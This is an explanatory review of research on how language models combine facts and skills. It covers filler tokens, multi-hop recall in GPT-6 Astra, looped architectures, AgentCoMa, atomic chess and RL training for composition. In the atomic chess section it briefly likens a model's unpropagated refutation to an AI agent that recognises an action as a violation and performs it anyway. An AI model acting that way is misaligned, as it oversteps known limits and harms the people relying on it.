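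Without filler tokens, the answer position takes its information directly from the question. In the middle layers of DeepSeek V3, up to 16% of the answer position's attention went to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4%, and 13 to 18% went to the filler tokens, which had taken information from the question and relayed it to the answer position.

When DeepSeek V3 adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the logit lens shows the first number at the first few dots and the second at later ones. If the model answers correctly, the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When it answers incorrectly, both numbers are still readable but the sum is missing, so the model has retrieved both facts but failed to combine them. This failure is the compositionality gap.

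Brauer and colleagues counted a value as present only if the top-ranked number matched it exactly, so a sum that was off by one would count as absent. Gemini's totals were often nearly right, so DeepSeek may have added the numbers imprecisely in some of the cases where the sum seemed to be missing. Adding two independent facts is also an easier kind of combination than chaining, so the results could differ for a bridge entity.

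To test whether the model uses the information stored at the dots, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied that information from the run on one question into the run on the other. In the second run's ranking of possible answers, the answer to the question they copied from then rose from about 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test with two facts and 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole row. Copying the other positions had very little effect.

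So the dots hold intermediate results in particular places, and the answer depends on them. But they don't amount to a hidden chain of thought, at least on the system of equations, where Brauer and colleagues compared the two. When the model writes out its steps, each intermediate result appears internally just before the model writes it. With filler, the results appear in order from lower layers to higher ones, as they do without filler, but are spread over many positions. The comparison is visual and covers one task, but it is consistent with the architecture, in which filler adds room for computation without adding sequential steps.

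### A question that grows one step at a time

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

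Subramani suspected the same thing, so he wrote 24 new prompts, most of which required chaining facts together. He told both models to answer immediately and checked that OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. To answer the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces the previous starting point with a description of it. "Belgrade" becomes the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, "the Danube" becomes the longest river through Ulm, and "Ulm" becomes the city where Albert Einstein was born.

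| Where the question starts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Accuracy falls unevenly as steps are added. The drop from 100% to 70% could come from a gap in knowledge, because which capital lies farthest down the Danube is a fairly obscure fact and Subramani doesn't report asking for it separately. Starting from Ulm instead of the Danube made almost no difference, perhaps because text about Ulm mentions the river so often that the model hardly needs a separate lookup. The last step is the clearest sign of a failure to combine facts. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, but adding that fact to the front of the chain cut its accuracy from 31 in 50 to 4 in 20.

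Length alone doesn't decide the result, as another pair of prompts shows. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used for sake. A longer version describes sake as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra was right every time on both, and Sol was right once in 40 attempts. The links in these prompts are all well known, which fits Subramani's estimate that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare. He puts Sol's limit at two or three.

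The percentages come from repeated attempts at a handful of questions, so they can't be generalized far beyond those questions. Subramani calls the study unsystematic. But the gap between the models is too large and consistent for the choice of prompts to explain it.

### Ten lookups without an error

On a test called n-hop lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% without written reasoning and Astra scored 100% on chains of up to ten hops. Astra's score is hard to reconcile with its 20% on the Einstein question unless the test supplied the facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did and as the test's name suggests. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow a long chain of given links, but not whether it can recall ten facts in a row.

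A chain of ten lookups doesn't need ten layers' worth of sequential work when all the links are available at once. In one step, the network can work out for every entry where two hops lead. In the next, it can join pairs of those results to get four hops, then eight, then sixteen:

hops covered after *k* rounds = 2^*k*

Ten hops therefore need only four rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves more generally that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can tell whether two points in a network are connected, which is thought to be impossible at a fixed depth. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but nobody has shown that Astra works this way. The method would also help little with facts in memory, because the model would have to recall every possible link before it knew which ones it needed.

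### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

About two days before the release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo notes that he called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that OpenAI had used the technique. He also said the company would share more about the architecture later, according to Fortune (2026).

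The limit on depth therefore comes from OpenAI itself, while the claim that Astra loops comes from a press report. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, thinks Astra is highly likely to loop, but points out that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops, assuming that a looped model has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4.

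In the system card, OpenAI writes that the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks that need an immediate numerical answer, but doesn't explain why. In the same part of the card, OpenAI says that the change in how well Astra can control the form of its written reasoning is not "differentially due to any architectural changes". OpenAI has found that this change accompanies the growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning, but the statement doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of that growth.

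It is also unclear whether Pachocki's "within a factor of two" refers to the depth for one token or for a whole text. In some looped designs, the early passes on one token can use the results of later passes on the tokens before it. The longest path through the computation then grows with the length of the text, even if each token goes through only a few loops. Filler tokens would add depth in such a network, which they can't do in an ordinary one.

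### Looping or better training

Looping could plausibly help with this problem. Subramani suggests that each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and that the model carries back far more information than a single written word could hold. The same remedy worked in the small networks of Zhang and colleagues. It would also explain how a model could improve so much while its total depth stayed within a factor of two.

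Published models show that looping is practical. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends its states through the same 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking, with 2.6 billion parameters, uses 48 layers four times. In one study that Raschka summarises, looping left the number of facts a model could store almost unchanged but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. This is what one would expect if looping helps a model use facts but not store them.

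The other evidence suggests a smaller role for looping. Raschka reports that in a comparison of looped and ordinary models with equal computing budgets, looping saved roughly 7 to 18% of the training computation needed for the same quality of text prediction. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data. Models were also getting better at combining facts before anyone reported looping in a leading model. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, scores had risen from under 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro.

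Subramani finds the claim that Astra is simply more intelligent unsatisfying, because some specific mechanism must allow the extra retrievals. That is a fair objection, but better training could supply such a mechanism. Experiments with separately learned facts suggest that a model has to practise a fact as a second step before it can use it there. If so, more varied training data would put usable copies of more facts into the upper layers, with no change to the architecture.

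Extra depth alone might also help a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that, in earlier experiments with open models, a model seemed to need only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it could solve without written steps, though this number is uncertain. If it holds, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about six. The UK institute's figures for Astra and Sol differ by a factor of nearly nine, so depth could account for much of the difference if Sol is about half as deep as Astra, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it is. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, so the estimate would be lower for a looped model.

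One set of tests requires no stored knowledge beyond simple arithmetic. Each prompt gives four variables small values and lists a series of steps such as b = b − d, and the model must work out the final value of one variable. Astra could follow chains about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4. Part of that lead came from predicting the result without doing every step, and on versions that block such shortcuts the lead was about threefold. Because these tests don't depend on recalling facts, Astra's advantage can't come only from extra chances to retrieve them. It must also be able to carry out more steps in sequence or do more in each step.

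Filler tokens still help Astra too. It solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems without written steps, and adding 500 counting tokens raised that by about 12 percentage points. Astra could therefore use more internal computation than it had without the filler.

Both causes probably contribute to Astra's results, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. OpenAI could measure this by running Astra on the same questions with different numbers of loops, if it has any, and testing each fact separately. One smaller model's developers have already done part of this by varying the number of loops while keeping the weights the same. Raschka reports that the model's score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming scores kept improving.

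Comparable results for other recent models are scarce. Anthropic's service blocked the arithmetic test on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, citing its rules against copying model outputs. Astra moved the limit by about two hops but didn't remove it. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer any of his fact questions in under two minutes, including the one about Einstein's birth city that Astra got wrong 16 times out of 20.

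## Combining skills and rules when the model can write out its steps

A model that writes out its steps can use many forward passes instead of one, which removes most of the problem for chains of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly all of Greenblatt's joined questions when it could reason in writing. But models that write out their steps still fail some tasks whose parts they can do, and a late or missing second lookup can't explain those failures.

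### A choice followed by a sum

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on everyday questions that need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. In one question, a garage holds one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. To find how many items go in the cabinet, the model has to pick out the drill, the cords and the blower, and then add 1 + 3 + 1.

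The models also answered a separate question for each step. In one, they had to say which items go into the cabinet. In the other, they were given the three kinds of item and had to find only the total. People wrote all the questions, including the 180 in the main test. The models, which had 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, saw two worked examples and wrote out their reasoning.

The 61 models answered both steps correctly in nearly 75% of cases when asked them separately, but their median score on the joined questions was 42%. For 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues chose as representative, the averages were 80% and 51%, a drop of 29 points. They also paid 45 people without special training to answer the same questions without a calculator. The table splits the 16 models by size.

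| Who answered | Commonsense step | Arithmetic step | Both steps | Joined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 78% | 84% | 66% | 33% |
| Ten models with 14 to 141 billion parameters | 94% | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| People | 84% | 89% | 79% | 83% |

The larger models did better than people on each step but about 20 points worse on the whole question. Different people answered the parts and the whole, so the last row compares groups, not individuals. It still shows that the joined questions aren't confusing in themselves.

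Alazraki and colleagues call the 29-point difference between the two averages the compositionality gap. It is not the share of questions a model fails after getting both parts right, but their breakdown of the errors allows a rough estimate of that share. In about 74% of the failures on joined questions, the model had solved both steps separately, which means that the 16 models failed about 45% of the questions whose parts they got right. The figure is about 59% for the smaller models and about 36% for the larger ones.

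The written steps show how such a failure can happen. In one question, a fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When Llama 3.3 70B only had to choose the qualifying events, it wrote that basketball has two teams of five, so ten players, and left it out. When it also had to count the medals, it wrote that each basketball match had at least 20 athletes because a session has several matches, and answered seven instead of three.

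Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, but this result is less certain because the researchers capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, and some reasoning models write more than that. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading commercial ones took only a small preliminary test. On 60 questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 88% on each step and 72% on the joined questions. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

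### Why mixing two kinds of reasoning might hurt more

The same 16 models did much better when both steps were of the same kind. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems from 2015, the drop was below one point. On Bamboogle, which joins two facts, the models got both parts right 53% of the time and the joined question 52% of the time.

The Bamboogle result understates how often the models failed to combine facts, because they sometimes answered the full question correctly despite getting a part wrong. By the same rough conversion as before, they failed about 17% of the questions whose parts they knew, which is still far below 45%.

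Alazraki and colleagues explain the difference by what models see in training. Text that mixes commonsense and arithmetic in one question is rare, they argue, so a model treats such a question as an arithmetic problem and doesn't use what it knows about mops, milk or power tools. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Length isn't the main cause. They added the unneeded numbers to the commonsense questions, which made these about as long as the joined ones. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81% to 63%, but it scored only 33% on the joined questions. For the largest models the extra numbers made little difference.
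- A method for detecting training data gave lower scores to the joined questions than to either step, which suggests that the models had met fewer texts like them.
- In two small models, the units most responsible for the answer to a joined question overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic step, but only by 3% and 10% with those for the commonsense step.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be large even in a model that used its commonsense knowledge properly. The method finds the units that contribute most to the correct answer, and the joined question and the arithmetic question have the same correct answer. In the garage example, both answers are "5", while the answer to the commonsense question is a list of tools. The joined and arithmetic questions are also worded almost identically.

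Another possible cause is that the need to choose isn't explicit in the joined question. "Which of the floors can be mopped?" calls for a choice, but to answer "How many square metres of floor do you mop?" the model has to work out that carpet doesn't count. When the researchers had the models ask and answer follow-up questions before the final answer, the average drop shrank only from 29 points to 27, so a lack of prompting to split the question can't be the whole cause.

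The order of the steps doesn't seem to matter much either. On 30 questions with the arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% and 70% on the two steps and 37% on the full questions. If its errors on the two steps had been independent and it had combined the steps perfectly, it would have scored 54%.

### Lacking a skill, or failing to apply it

When a model fails a long problem, you can't tell from the wrong answer which step went wrong. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) find that step by giving the model more and more of the solution. A larger model splits each problem into steps, solves them, and rewrites the problem several times, each time with one more step solved. The fewest solved steps the tested model needs to finish the problem show where it gets stuck.

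In one example problem, a farmer named Janet sells the eggs she doesn't use. The model must add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total, and multiply the number left by the price. Suppose it fails the original problem and still fails when told how many eggs she uses, but succeeds when also told how many are left. It is then getting stuck on the subtraction. Testing it on the subtraction alone would show whether it can't subtract or can't do so in the middle of this problem.

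An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on date and time arithmetic, school mathematics and harder mathematics. Models with similar overall scores got stuck at different points. One group of 61 problems required converting units, calculating with durations, converting back and putting the answer in a set format. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 67% of them without help and the rest with some help. Llama 3.2 3B solved 10% without help and failed 59% even when every step but the last was done for it.

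They conclude that some models can't do single steps reliably, that others have the skills but can't coordinate them, and that testing skills separately makes models look more capable than they are. The distinction is useful, but their tests of single skills are too unreliable to show how common each kind of failure is. On school mathematics, the models scored 11 to 29% at extracting the numbers from a text, yet they solved 78 to 94% of the complete problems, which requires extracting the numbers. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored about 70% on each skill in the 61 problems above. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 17% of the five-step problems, but it solved 67%. Some single steps must have been harder, or less clear, on their own than in context.

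Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *From A and B to A+B*, logically linked pairs of whole mathematics problems to make new ones and tested 14 models on them. Even a simple link reduced performance significantly, although the mathematics stayed the same. Some of that drop would occur if models had no difficulty combining problems, because a model can make a mistake on either problem in a pair.

Giving the models the solved parts removes that objection. *Ineq-Comp* tests models that write formal proofs for a computer to check. It starts from elementary inequalities and makes new ones by duplicating variables, rewriting the algebra or joining several steps. The new problems remain easy for people, but most of the models struggled with them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters did relatively well, but its performance still dropped by 20%, and a gap remained in the 671-billion-parameter version.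 The models did poorly even when they were given formal proofs of the parts.

### Working out what a question requires

Some short questions require a complete list that they don't mention. For example, to work out how many European Union member states are landlocked and don't use the euro, a model has to know all 27 members, realise that it needs to go through the whole list, and apply both conditions correctly.

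Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, built 4,800 multiple-choice questions of this type in 17 languages. Open models answered 16 to 44% of them correctly. When asked to produce the underlying lists, they scored 5 to 37 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong entries. The researchers traced the failures to three stages:

- **Completeness:** the model doesn't know the whole list.
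- **Awareness:** it doesn't identify what the question requires.
- **Application:** it has what it needs but reasons incorrectly.

Missing knowledge is clearly a large part of the problem here, unlike in the garage questions. It doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because giving the models retrieved text raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points. More computation when answering added at most 4.4 points. The small gain from retrieval doesn't prove that the models failed at reasoning, though, because retrieved text may leave out part of a long list.

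Awareness also matters in tasks where no knowledge is missing. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) examines whether models can learn a combined task from examples in the prompt. Success depended heavily on recognising that the task was a combination and matching each basic skill to the right step. Models can't learn every combination separately instead, because the number grows too fast, with 20 skills and three steps already giving 20³ = 8,000 combinations.

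### A familiar game under a changed rule

In the tasks so far, the rules are the usual ones. Atomic chess changes one rule of a game that models know well. The board, pieces and notation stay the same, but every capture causes an explosion that also removes adjacent pieces. A move that wins a piece in ordinary chess can therefore destroy the player's own position.

Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than any model in the AgentCoMa test. They chose 200 positions from real games where the best move in standard chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. On these positions, the models' moves reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much, on average, under atomic rules as under standard rules. More reasoning narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

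The models did use the new rule. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti report that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the prompt. They also report that the difference between the two sets of rules did not show up in positions they hadn't selected for a conflict with ordinary chess. If the models were generally weaker at atomic chess, the difference should have shown up there too. The ratios therefore measure how models do when habit and the new rule disagree, not how well they play atomic chess overall.

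In some of the written reasoning, the model correctly works out that a move is bad under atomic rules and then plays it. Co and Konuganti call this *unpropagated refutation* and compare it to an AI agent that identifies an action as a violation and carries it out anyway. However, written reasoning doesn't always show what determined an answer. Lehmann and colleagues found traces in which a model seemed to settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Something similar could be happening here, with the habit from ordinary chess fixing the move before the model writes its analysis.

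A transformer trained on chess shows a similar gap between following rules and planning with them. In *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the model consistently made legal moves in positions and variants it had never seen, but its strategy was more limited and it played worse than programs that search through possible moves.

### Training models to combine skills

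If models fail because they have practised skills mostly in isolation, more practice at each skill shouldn't help much, while practice at combining them should. Several groups have tested this with reinforcement learning.

In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, practice on separate skills carried over poorly to problems that combined them. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they still failed when a solution needed both.

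In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the test stricter by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, for example by deleting repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model further in one of three ways. Two used rewards, and in the third the model imitated its own correct solutions. The test nested functions that hadn't appeared in this second stage of training, as in func_15(func_16("abc")).

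| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model trained on pairs had never practised three functions together, so it had learned something more general than the pairs. It also reached about 15% with four functions. In the earlier experiment with dated historical events, however, training on joined questions helped only a little with longer ones.

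The kinds of error changed as well. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers to three-function problems. Without reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the wrong answers ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions were nested. After that training, no wrong answers ignored the combination, and 55% went wrong only in carrying out a single function. The model still combined functions imperfectly. Its accuracy on three functions was below the roughly 51% expected from applying each function correctly 80% of the time.

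Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, a different task in which the player has to reach a target number using a given set of numbers. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of the three-number problems with this practice, compared with about 17% without it. A model that had the same practice but lacked the Countdown skills failed completely.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a new ability. Reinforcement learning might only make a model more likely to use abilities it already had. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that pattern, and no new way of reasoning, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. They taught some models to work forwards from the start of a problem, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do either. Reinforcement learning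 brought the models that knew both methods to at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60%.

These models had already practised problems with two to five steps before reinforcement learning began, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model had practised only single functions in its string task. But pretraining data contains many nested expressions, especially in computer code, so Llama may have already learned to work from the inside out. If so, training on pairs taught it to apply this method to the new functions.

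To rule out such prior habits, a researcher has to control everything the model has read. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did this with a small artificial language of symbol changes and rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even when the original had far more attempts. This supports the view that training can build new combinations, at least in a small artificial setting.

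There is less dispute that training on combined problems helps models combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one is a number in the other, and trained models on the pairs. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

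Some forms of combination remain difficult even after such training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that the models could reuse what they had learned in arrangements they hadn't seen. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) earlier than lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

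### New connections between known results

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the general problem with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Patel asked why models that had memorised almost everything people have written hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that two separate facts about a symptom pointed to a cure.

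Models have since made discoveries, at least in mathematics. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on October 6, 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The three that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

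A first proof of an open problem combines established results in a way that nobody had managed before, and it may also contain a new idea. A computer check can't separate the two, because it shows only that each step follows from the ones before. To find out how much of a proof is a new combination of known methods, a specialist has to trace its steps through the literature.

The way OpenAI ran its model gives some evidence that the model did the combining itself. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so in most cases nobody was guiding it from one method to the next. It solved or advanced about 9% of the problems. The other 91% can't be counted as a compositionality gap, since nobody knows whether existing methods are enough to solve them.

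Another result from that autumn clearly relied on a known method. Elliptic curves are equations whose *rank* measures how rich their supply of solutions in fractions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) traces the technique to work by the mathematician Noam Elkies in 2006. Extending an existing method, as these searches did, is a more modest achievement than joining two that nobody had connected.

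The person in Patel's example also notices the connection without being asked. The October results don't test this, because OpenAI's model worked on problems it had been given. A stated problem implies that there is something to find, much as "Which of the floors can be mopped?" implies that there is a choice to make.
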